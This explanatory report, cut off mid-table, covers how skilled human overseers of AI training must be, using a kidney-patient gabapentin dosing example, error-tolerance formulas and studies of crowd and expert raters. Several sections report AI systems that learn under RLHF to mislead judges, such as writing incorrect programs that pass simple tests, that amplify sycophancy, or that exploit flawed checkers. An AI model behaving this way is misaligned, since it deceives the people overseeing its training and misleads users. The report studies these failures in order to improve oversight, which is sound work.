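# How Much Skill Human Overseers of AI Training Need

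## What overseers of AI training do and what their skill consists of

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly on human judgments. People read what a system has written and compare, grade or correct it, and the developers then adjust the system to produce more of what those people approved. An overseer is a person whose judgments are used to train an AI system or to check its training. Many overseers are annotators, who label, compare or grade outputs directly. Some are crowd workers, whom developers recruit through open online platforms without requiring any training in the subject. Others are domain experts, with professional or doctoral-level knowledge of what they judge. The oversight protocol is the fixed procedure that determines what overseers see, what question they answer, and what happens to the answer.

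A developer who hires overseers with too little skill trains the system on their mistakes. Requiring more skill than the work needs wastes money, and in some subjects the developer will run out of qualified people.

### From a judgment to a trained system

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its usual stages. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, and fine-tune it on good answers that people wrote by hand. Annotators then pick the better of two answers the model gave to the same question, since people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. From these choices the developers build a reward model, a second model that scores an answer to a question by predicting how much overseers would like it. Finally,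 the fine-tuned model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Most reward models rest on an equation that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an overseer prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability that an overseer prefers A is one half. If three in four overseers prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

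The equation uses only the gap between scores, so a choice between two bad answers shows which is less bad but not whether either is acceptable. The equation also doesn't include ground truth, the correct answer as known independently of the overseers. If three overseers in four prefer the wrong answer, it gets the higher score, and the reward model extends that preference to similar answers that no human reads. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point because, as Liu and colleagues explain, it may otherwise start exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. The penalty limits how much a bad verdict can change the system, but it does not correct the verdict.

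Who counts as skilled depends on what the developers want the judgments for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. First, annotators may apply the developers' own preferences to new cases. OpenAI's researchers took this view with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and screened applicants for agreement with the researchers' own judgments, using 75 percent as a soft cutoff. Second, annotators may supply evidence about some fact. Coyne places Anthropic's early work here, because its researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. Third, annotators may have authority as representatives of the public, in which case a random sample is the right pool and expertise is irrelevant. When a question has a correct answer, skill has to mean a tendency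 to be right, because agreement with the developers is useful only to the extent that they know the answer.

### A drug dose for a patient with kidney disease

Suppose that a doctor asks an AI system how much gabapentin to give a patient with nerve pain after shingles. The patient is a woman of 80 who weighs 60 kg and has stable kidney disease. Her blood contains 1.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Her kidneys also have to remove the drug, so she needs less of it than other people. St. Mary's Medical Park Pharmacy's *Gabapentin capsules, for oral use* (2025), a US drug label, ties the dose to creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function in millilitres per minute, and supplies a formula for estimating it:

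clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for women

The AI system's answer sets out the formula, gives a clearance of 33 mL/min and recommends 400 mg twice a day. That dose is within the label's range for a clearance between 30 and 59, which is 400 to 1,400 mg a day. But the calculation omits the factor for women. With it, the clearance is 28 and the label's range falls to between 200 and 700 mg, taken once a day, so the recommended 800 mg a day is too much.

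A layperson, a nurse and a kidney specialist each judge the answer. The layperson sees a formula and tidy arithmetic and probably approves. The nurse knows that kidney patients get reduced doses, sees a reduced dose, and may well approve too. The specialist has the best chance of noticing the missing factor, but could still miss it on the fortieth answer of the afternoon. A layperson could catch it with school arithmetic if given the label, ten minutes and an instruction to redo the calculation.

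Real chatbots have made errors of this kind. In the summer of 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues gave six free chatbots three cases of kidney patients who needed antibiotics (*User Beware*, 2026). The recommended doses agreed with the literature 63 percent of the time on average, and between 28 and 94 percent depending on the chatbot. One answer worked correctly through the clearance equations, then recommended a daily dose well below the accepted range and got the unit conversion wrong. The researchers warn that the equations could look quite convincing to someone reading quickly. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche tested four chatbots from 2024 and found that three gave worse answers as kidney function declined (*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, 2026). Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, which would leave overseers looking for rarer ones.

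Professionals are not a perfect standard either. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* summarizes a trial in which the dosage error rate for drugs that the kidneys excrete was 49 percent in the control group and 33 percent where software warned the pharmacist.

### The components of skill

The specialist, the nurse and the layperson differ in more than subject knowledge. An overseer also draws on care, the ability to follow an argument, calibration, resistance to persuasion and an understanding of the protocol. People acquire these in different ways, for instance knowledge through study and calibration through feedback, so being good at one is only weak evidence of being good at another.

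Subject knowledge lets an overseer notice what is missing from an answer, such as the 0.85. But that knowledge is narrow, and the overseer may not notice where it ends. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes how experts learn when to trust themselves through long feedback within their field, but a problem from outside the field that looks similar on the surface can trigger the same confidence without the knowledge behind it. For example, the kidney specialist may feel as sure about the patient's shingles as about the patient's kidneys.

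That is a failure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. In an example from *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a well-calibrated person who reports 70 percent confidence across a set of judgments is right about 70 percent of the time. Someone can be ignorant and still be calibrated. A layperson who answers "fifty-fifty" on every pair of doses, and is right half the time, is perfectly calibrated, and a developer can act on the answer by sending the item to someone else. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) proposes that calibration determines a human reviewer's value in a team with an AI.

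Care means doing the check every time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, and the majority verdict on whether an output was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They attribute much of the inconsistency to people having no settled opinion to report, so carelessness explains only part of the figure. Still, that is a large change for a filter that doesn't test annotators' knowledge.

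Following an argument is the ability to check reasoning one could not have produced. The layperson who has never heard of the 0.85 can understand someone who points to it on the label. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay calling for experiments on human judges, suggests as a question for research that this ability might carry over between subjects even though expertise does not. The answer matters to any plan for using non-experts.

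Overseers can't be assumed to resist persuasion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, a chatbot that had been wrong in every earlier conversation persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for one that had always been right. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 21 percent of the time and the always-right one 67 percent. Overseers often work without such feedback, because nobody has the correct answer to show them. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought resisted best, and flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

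The evidence is mixed on whether subject knowledge protects people against bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those with access to sound ChatGPT advice scored 84.9 percent on six written cases, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six scored 73.3 percent. The physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that when software flagged aneurysms that were not there, the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent, while the share for very experienced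 readers stayed at 63 percent. That study had only nine readers. Sánchez (2026), reviewing the wider medical literature in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also found that the evidence of harm came from smaller or non-randomized studies. Long practice at one narrow task may protect people in a way that general professional training does not.

An overseer also has to understand the protocol, starting with the question being asked. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recounts an informal test in which two experts, one of them lying, argued over a problem in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. Developers cause some of this confusion with vague instructions. Coyne points to OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves annotators to guess whether to apply company policy, community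 standards or their own. A specialist told to pick the "better" of two answers about gabapentin might reward the clearer explanation over the safer dose.

### What each protocol requires

Designers choose protocols partly to shift the work from scarce abilities to common ones. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an interface in which annotators first score each answer separately on points such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the answers side by side. The screen shows reference notes so that annotators don't have to rely on intuition. For the drug dose, that would mean showing the annotator the label, so that they could read it carefully instead of relying on memory. The screen also shows an analysis of the user's intent written by the model being trained, so the annotator has to be able to disagree with that analysis.

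The table shows how five protocols would apply to the dose. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Decomposition, the core of amplification, means that a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for assistants. A rubric is a written list of grading criteria, which a model often applies.

| Protocol | What the overseer does | Skill the designer counts on | Skill the designer hopes to do without |
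|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | Picks the better of two recommended doses | Recognizing the better answer on sight; care | Working out the dose oneself |
| Marking steps of reasoning | Marks each line of the calculation right or wrong | Knowledge of each step; steady care | Judging the whole answer at once |
| Writing a rubric | Lists what a correct answer must contain, such as the factor for women | Subject knowledge; foreseeing likely errors; exact wording | An expert at every grading |
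| Judging a debate | Reads the case for 800 mg and the case for a lower dose, and picks a winner | Following an argument; resistance to persuasion | Subject knowledge; finding the flaw unaided |
| Decomposing a question | Splits "what dose?" into questions about kidney function, the label and other drugs, then combines the answers | Seeing which parts matter and how they fit; understanding the protocol | Knowing enough to answer the whole question |

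The last column lists measures that may help, some with better support than others. A rubric, for example, only moves the expert's work earlier, and an expert who does not think of the 0.85 while writing it will not be there to catch the error when it appears. Marking steps works best on errors that are written down, because omissions are easier to miss.

### Skill relative to task, protocol and system

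How much skill an overseer needs depends on the task and the oversight protocol, so no fixed credential can define how much is enough. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by what people can manage. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge the result. In harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle to see without help, and in the hardest, the flaws are themselves hard to judge. The paper uses the board game Go to show how a protocol can reduce the skill needed. A novice cannot rate a single move by a champion program, but if two copies of the program play the game to the end, the novice can count the score and see which side won. The rules of Go determine the winner, whereas a dispute about a drug dose has to end in some fact that the judge can check, such as a line on the label.

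The skill overseers need also depends on the ability of the system, which changes during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text. After the model was trained on a reward model that imitated human verdicts on the same kind of task, readers approved its answers 6 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more correct. The readers' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than guessing between the two options. In programming, where the judges were students with Python experience, the error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. These students typically checked a program with two or three simple tests,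 and the trained model learned to write incorrect programs that passed such tests. The models were small by current standards and the time limits were tight, but the judges had not become less skilled, so judging the trained model took more skill than judging the untrained one.

Whether overseers are skilled enough therefore depends on the task, the protocol and the system. They are skilled enough if training on their judgments makes the system right more often, not just approved more often. A layperson with the label might be able to catch the missing factor for women. But the label's formula applies only to patients whose kidney function is stable. In one of the cases that Hambrick and colleagues used, a 25-year-old woman's creatinine had doubled in a day to 3.0 mg/dL, and she had passed no urine for 24 hours. The formula gives her a clearance of about 27 mL/min, close to that of the 80-year-old,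 although her kidneys have almost stopped working. If an AI system used the formula for her and calculated correctly, the layperson with the label would not notice that the formula didn't apply, and the nurse might not either.

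## Working out how much error the training can absorb

To work out how skilled overseers must be, a developer has to know how much random and systematic error the training can absorb. Random errors, such as misreading a line late in the afternoon, differ from one overseer or occasion to the next. Systematic errors are ones that most overseers make on the same items. For example, a nurse who doesn't notice that a formula fails for a patient whose kidneys have shut down probably won't notice tomorrow either, and neither will most other nurses. There is a simple formula for how much random error the training can absorb, but none for systematic error, and a small amount of systematic error can do far more damage.

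### What random error costs

Suppose overseers choose between two answers, one of them correct, and pick the wrong one with probability e on every item. If each right choice counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, the average over many choices is (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e. Perfect overseers would average 1 and people flipping coins would average 0, so 1 − 2e is the share of the signal that remains.

The signal has to stand out from chance variation in the average, and that variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of judgments. If the signal is half as strong, the developer needs four times as many judgments. In general,

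data needed = data needed with perfect overseers × 1 / (1 − 2e)²

With an error rate of e = 0.1, the developer needs about 1.6 times the data, with e = 0.3 about 6 times, and with e = 0.4 25 times. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) derives this factor for a model that learns from randomly flipped labels to sort items into two classes, and proves that no other method can reduce it. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) derives the same factor for comparisons between pairs.

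Random error also shrinks the gaps between a reward model's scores. If 90 percent of careful overseers would prefer answer A, the Bradley-Terry equation puts A's score about 2.2 above the other answer's. If 30 percent of the choices are then flipped at random, only 66 percent favour A, and the gap falls to about 0.7. A developer who knows e can correct for this, and *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does so in a method that trains directly on preferences. The correction restores the gap on average but not the lost information, so the developer still needs the extra data.

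Experiments with artificial errors suggest that training can tolerate many errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained language models to program, using automatic tests instead of human graders, and deliberately reversed some of the verdicts. Their main model wrote several programs for each problem. When the researchers reversed every verdict on a problem 20 percent of the time, the model's final score was within about 1 percentage point of its score with clean verdicts. At 30 percent it was within about 2 points, although the margins of error were wider than these differences. At 40 percent the score dropped substantially. Reversing verdicts on individual programs did more harm, lowering the score by about 4 points at an error rate of 10 percent.

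The amount of error that training can absorb varies between models. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders in *Checking the Checkers*. In one of these studies, a model lost less than 4 points on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, while a different model collapsed at 30 percent.

An overseer who approves or rejects single answers has two error rates, the share of wrong answers approved and the share of correct answers rejected. The surviving signal is 1 minus both rates. For example, a layperson who rejects 5 percent of correct doses and approves 55 percent of wrong ones would leave a signal of 1 − 0.05 − 0.55 = 0.4, the same as someone who gets 30 percent of comparisons wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training on such verdicts and predicts that the system still learns, though more slowly, as long as the signal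 is above zero. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero wrong answers come to dominate. Wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with a signal of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong approvals, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### Voting and weighting

A developer can also reduce random error by asking several people about the same item. The mathematics goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns majority votes between two options, by voters who are competent (right more often than not) and independent (one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely).

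If five annotators are each right 70 percent of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 0.309, because there are ten ways to choose the three. The chance of exactly four is 0.360 and of all five 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With more annotators, the figure approaches 100 percent.

| Accuracy of one annotator | Data needed with single judgments | Majority of five | Majority of eleven |
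|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 times | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 2.8 times | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 70% | 6.3 times | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 60% | 25 times | 68.3% | 75.3% |

Extra judgments usually help more when they cover new items than when several people vote on the same item. With annotators who are 70 percent accurate and one judgment per item, a developer needs 6.3 times as many judgments as with perfect annotators. If five people vote on every item, the error rate falls to 16 percent and the developer needs only 2.2 times as many items, but 11 times as many judgments. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) also finds that voting until every label is nearly certain takes slightly more labels than learning from single noisy ones. Voting makes sense when items are scarce or expensive, or when each verdict matters by itself, as in a test set.

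A simple majority also treats all annotators alike. Suppose that one annotator is 90 percent accurate and two others are 60 percent accurate. Their majority is right 79 percent of the time, which is worse than the best annotator alone. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how accurate each annotator is without knowing any correct answers. For approve-or-reject judgments it works like this:

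1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that person wrongly approves and wrongly rejects.
3. Use these rates to work out, for each item, the probability that the answer is correct. Annotators who make fewer errors count for more.
4. Estimate the annotators' error rates again from the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

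If an annotator is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the weight in the third step is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator is right. The 90 percent annotator has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.2. Each 60 percent annotator has odds of 3 to 2 and a weight of 0.4. When both weaker annotators disagree with the stronger one, their combined weight is 0.8, so the stronger one outweighs them and is right in 80 percent of such cases.

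The basic method assumes that annotators err independently once the correct answer is fixed. If ten laypeople approve the 800 mg of gabapentin and the kidney specialist rejects it, the first step marks the specialist wrong. If most items are like that, the method rates the specialist as the least reliable person in the group.

### Where voting stops helping

Suppose that annotators are 80 percent accurate on nine tenths of the items, but only 20 percent accurate on the other tenth, where most of them fall for the same mistake. A single annotator is right 74 percent of the time overall. With eleven votes, the majority is right on 98.8 percent of the easier items and 1.2 percent of the harder ones, which gives

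0.9 × 0.988 + 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.89

A majority vote of eleven annotators is about 89 percent accurate, and adding more votes cannot raise accuracy above 90 percent. Voting lowers accuracy on the harder items, because a single annotator is right a fifth of the time and a majority of eleven almost never is. A reward model trained on those items learns the wrong answer, and more data reinforces that answer.

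An average error rate hides this problem. If annotators were 74 percent accurate on every item, a majority vote of eleven would be correct 96 percent of the time. But a developer who knows only that the annotators average 74 percent can't tell whether they are equally accurate on every item.

Real overseers are bound to share some mistakes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists reasons people give wrong answers, including cognitive biases, missing subject knowledge and too little capacity to work through the question. People with similar training share many of these limitations. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption notoriously violated, and prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which nine leading AI judges together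 were worth about two independent votes.

### Why training makes systematic error worse

So far the items have stayed the same, but in training they change because the system learns to produce whatever scores well. If overseers wrongly approve some kind of answer, training rewards the system for producing more of it.

Using a flawed reward model to select answers can make a rare mistake common. Suppose that the reward model has learned from its overseers to score one kind of wrong answer above every correct answer, and that the system writes such answers 1 percent of the time. If the developers have the system write 100 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, they will keep a wrong answer whenever the 100 include at least one of this kind, which happens 63 percent of the time.

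Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result for ideal training with a penalty for straying from the original model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly the training favours high-scoring answers. If a wrong answer scores 2 points above the right one, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by about 7, and with β = 3 by about 400. An answer's probability before training matters too, since a high score can't make an answer more likely if the system never writes it.

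Shapira and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. For each question, they produced 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets, agreement with the mistake rose on those questions and fell on the rest. They trace such gaps to the people who supply the preferences. One possible cause is that raters lack knowledge, since a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it.

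Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer, and planted errors in the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. A checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. But when the checker wrongly approved any answer close enough to the right one, the models learned to get close and then stopped improving. By about the fiftieth training step, the checker was approving nearly everything, which left almost nothing to learn from.

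In other runs the checker approved any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that one model reached 85.6 percent accuracy with a clean checker. Its accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent with one chosen word and ended at 0.6 percent with another, after the model adopted a worse way of working. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even if wrong approvals are very rare at the start, so a low error rate before training does not rule one out. However, the tasks were simple, and a planted keyword is much easier to find than most human blind spots.

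Some systematic errors do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests approved some faulty programs. This inflated the training scores, but accuracy on new problems didn't suffer, and the wrong approvals didn't spread over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the system can find and reproduce it. This evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. No theory yet predicts the damage from exploitable errors the way the formula for random error does. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that the same pressure will affect AI systems that do safety research, with their mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

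### Wen and colleagues' experiment and its critics

In the best-known test with human judges, a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers and student programmers misjudged a model's answers more often after RLHF. Most of the change came from wrong approvals. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers approved 41.0 percent of the original model's answers and 65.1 percent of the trained model's. For programs, the figures were 29.6 and 47.9 percent. Overall, readers misjudged 58.5 percent of the trained model's answers. An error rate e that high makes 1 − 2e negative, so more verdicts of that quality would push a system away from the truth.

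The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. They paid the judges more for correct verdicts, and the judges spent at least as long on the trained model's answers as on the original's. The increase didn't come from a few gullible people, since 71 percent of the readers and 90 percent of the programmers got worse. When the researchers trained the models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. But the researchers didn't compare judges with different levels of skill, so the experiment can't show how much skill would have prevented the effect.

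In 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the experiment. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that, by an AI model's assessment, some 86 to 88 percent of the questions had become impossible to answer. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward answers only for being plausible, not for being correct. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories and a newer model, in one of the two reading set-ups, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall while the scores rose, as it had in the original set-up. The choice of model therefore seems to matter as well.

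Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that many developers cut long texts. The team also said it had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

The critics have a strong case that the experiment exaggerates what ordinary training does. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They also didn't repeat the part with human judges, so the finding that experienced people misjudged the trained model's answers more often still stands. Much of the jump to 72 percent came from giving the full stories to both the system and the reward model, but the critics didn't test these changes separately, so it isn't clear how much depended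 on the reward model seeing the stories.

### A procedure for setting the requirement

A developer can estimate both kinds of error with a test set and repeated votes. The procedure below is for overseers who compare or grade answers directly. Debate has its own error bounds, and in amplification, errors can multiply through a tree of subtasks.

1. Collect a few hundred answers that the system is producing now, including many that the reward model scores highly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why ordinary questions aren't enough. Overseers may be wrong on only a tiny fraction of them, but training can steer the system towards exactly that fraction.

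2. Establish the correct answers by a slower and more expensive route, for example by giving several specialists as much time as they want. Where even that doesn't settle the answer, the test can't measure systematic error.

3. Have about eleven of the intended overseers judge each item separately, with the same instructions and time limits as in the real work. With only a few votes per item, bad luck can look like a shared mistake.

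4. Count the items on which most overseers are wrong. Their share is an estimate of systematic error. If it is 10 percent of 200 items, the true figure is probably between 6 and 14 percent. On the remaining items, the average share of wrong votes is an estimate of the random error e.

5. For random error, work out the cost from 1 / (1 − 2e)². Annotators who are 70 percent accurate need four times as many judgments as annotators who are 90 percent accurate, so the better annotators are worth up to four times the price per judgment. If they cost more than that, buy more judgments from the cheaper ones.

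6. For systematic error, look at what the failed items have in common, starting with wrong approvals. Then give the same items to similar overseers under a different protocol, and to more skilled overseers under the old one. If laypeople catch the missing factor for women once they have the drug label and ten minutes, the developer needs a better protocol and not a specialist. If they still approve the formula for the 25-year-old whose kidneys have stopped working, the developer needs someone who knows when it doesn't apply.

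7. Repeat the test as training goes on. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, on the system's own answers, at least at the start and the end. They cite a study of an AI grader that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one.

The result is a limit on random error and a list of mistakes that the overseers must not have in common. How soon a trusted check has to catch those mistakes depends on how they affect the system. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect checker on every tenth training step was enough to delay progress that would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing a collapse took one on every second step.

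## Choosing between crowd workers, trained annotators and domain experts

When a test shows that overseers share a blind spot, the developer has to find people who don't have it. It can choose from crowd workers, annotators it has trained for the task, and domain experts. Crowd workers can match experts when the task needs only knowledge that most adults have, but they fall behind when a wrong answer looks right to someone who doesn't know the subject. Experts often disagree and make mistakes too, and they have no special authority on what other people like or value.

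### Simple labels

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) is the classic evidence for crowds. It compared workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with experts on five language tasks. In one task, people rated 100 headlines for six emotions on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then measured the correlation between these ratings and those of a group of experts, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A single expert scored 0.58 on average, and a single crowd worker scored 0.42. Averaging the ratings of four crowd workers gave results about as good as one expert's.

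The number of crowd workers needed to match one expert varied a lot between emotions. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten were not enough.

On another task, ten workers voted on whether one sentence followed from another. Their majority agreed with the expert label 89.7 percent of the time, while experts had agreed with each other on 91 to 96 percent of such items. Workers also chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, and the majority differed from the expert label only once. In that case the expert label was wrong, because it identified the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers chose the correct meaning. All 21,690 labels for the five tasks cost $25.82.

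These tasks involved short texts, and the workers only had to pick an option or enter a number. A developer who needs such labels today would probably compare the crowd with an AI model rather than with an expert. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 165 US crowd workers agreed with the reference annotators less often than language models did. The models agreed with those annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The crowd's labels still provided some useful information, since workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts.

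### Longer texts and translations

Crowd workers have more trouble with longer texts. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared ratings of 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early and weak language model. Three English teachers rated every story from 1 to 5, and groups of crowd workers used the same scale, with three ratings per story. For relevance to the assigned topic, the teachers gave the human stories 3.82 on average and the GPT-2 stories 2.54. Three groups of crowd workers gave the human stories averages between 3.46 and 3.71, and a fourth gave the GPT-2 stories 3.44, almost as high as the lowest of those three averages.

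Part of the problem was carelessness. About 42 percent of the crowd's ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, whereas the teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. The way the stories were presented also mattered. Crowd workers could see much of the difference when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, rating the human story 3.49 for relevance and the GPT-2 story 2.70.

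Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison on machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators marked every error in news translations from ten sources per language pair, two or three of them human translators and the rest AI systems. The researchers treated the resulting ranking of the sources as the standard. Crowd workers and other professionals rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also had ratings from the competition that the AI systems had originally entered.

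Ten sources make 45 pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs each group ordered the same way as the standard, calculated from the published scores. Guessing would get about half right.

| Who rated the translations | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Other professionals, scale of 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Crowd workers, scale of 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Raters in the original competition | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

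The crowd did well on German but was little better than guessing on Chinese. In the competition, crowd workers ranked the one human translation from Chinese last of nine, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation. The competition's raters for German were researchers and translators, but they did worse than the crowd workers who used the other scale. Their scores were noisier because they had rated less than half as many passages per system, but the result still suggests that qualifications don't make up for a weak protocol.

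Some of the errors were systematic. One of the German translations was a deliberately free paraphrase. The professionals ranked it third, while the competition's raters ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to rate. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, also cites evidence that crowd workers judge the form of a text more than its content.

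Training can close the part of the gap that comes from inexperience with the task. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. A trained annotator without a teaching certificate could get that practice, but it wouldn't give them specialist knowledge they lack, such as Chinese or kidney medicine.

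### Graduate-level science

The best-known evidence on whether a capable person with a search engine can replace an expert comes from GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its 448 multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and experts wrote them so that a web search would not give away the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting items where the experts later identified a mistake. Highly skilled people from outside the subject got 34 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

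The gap between experts and outsiders is probably smaller in ordinary work, because these questions were written so that outsiders couldn't look up the answers. Answering a question is also harder than judging an answer that comes with an explanation. Still, the outsiders had time, ability and web access, and they scored only 9 points above guessing, so a developer can't assume that a clever generalist will find the right answer by searching for longer.

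AI models have since come close to perfect scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45 percent as of September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The human scores above are for the full set and can't be compared directly with this one. The subset includes only questions that two experts had answered correctly and most outsiders had not, so the experts' score on it would be high by design. But when an expert and a leading model disagree on a question of this kind, the developer can no longer presume that the expert is right. The expert is more useful for finding specific faults in the model's reasoning than for providing an alternative answer.

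In medicine, laypeople's ratings can even fall as experts' ratings rise. In a small study reported in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete, but they placed more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians rated as more accurate. If these results hold up, training on lay ratings could make one system more accurate and another less accurate.

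### How to read agreement figures

In most of these studies nobody knows the ground truth, so the researchers report how often people agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement. Suppose that two nurses each approve or reject the same 100 drug doses:

| | Second nurse approves | Second nurse rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
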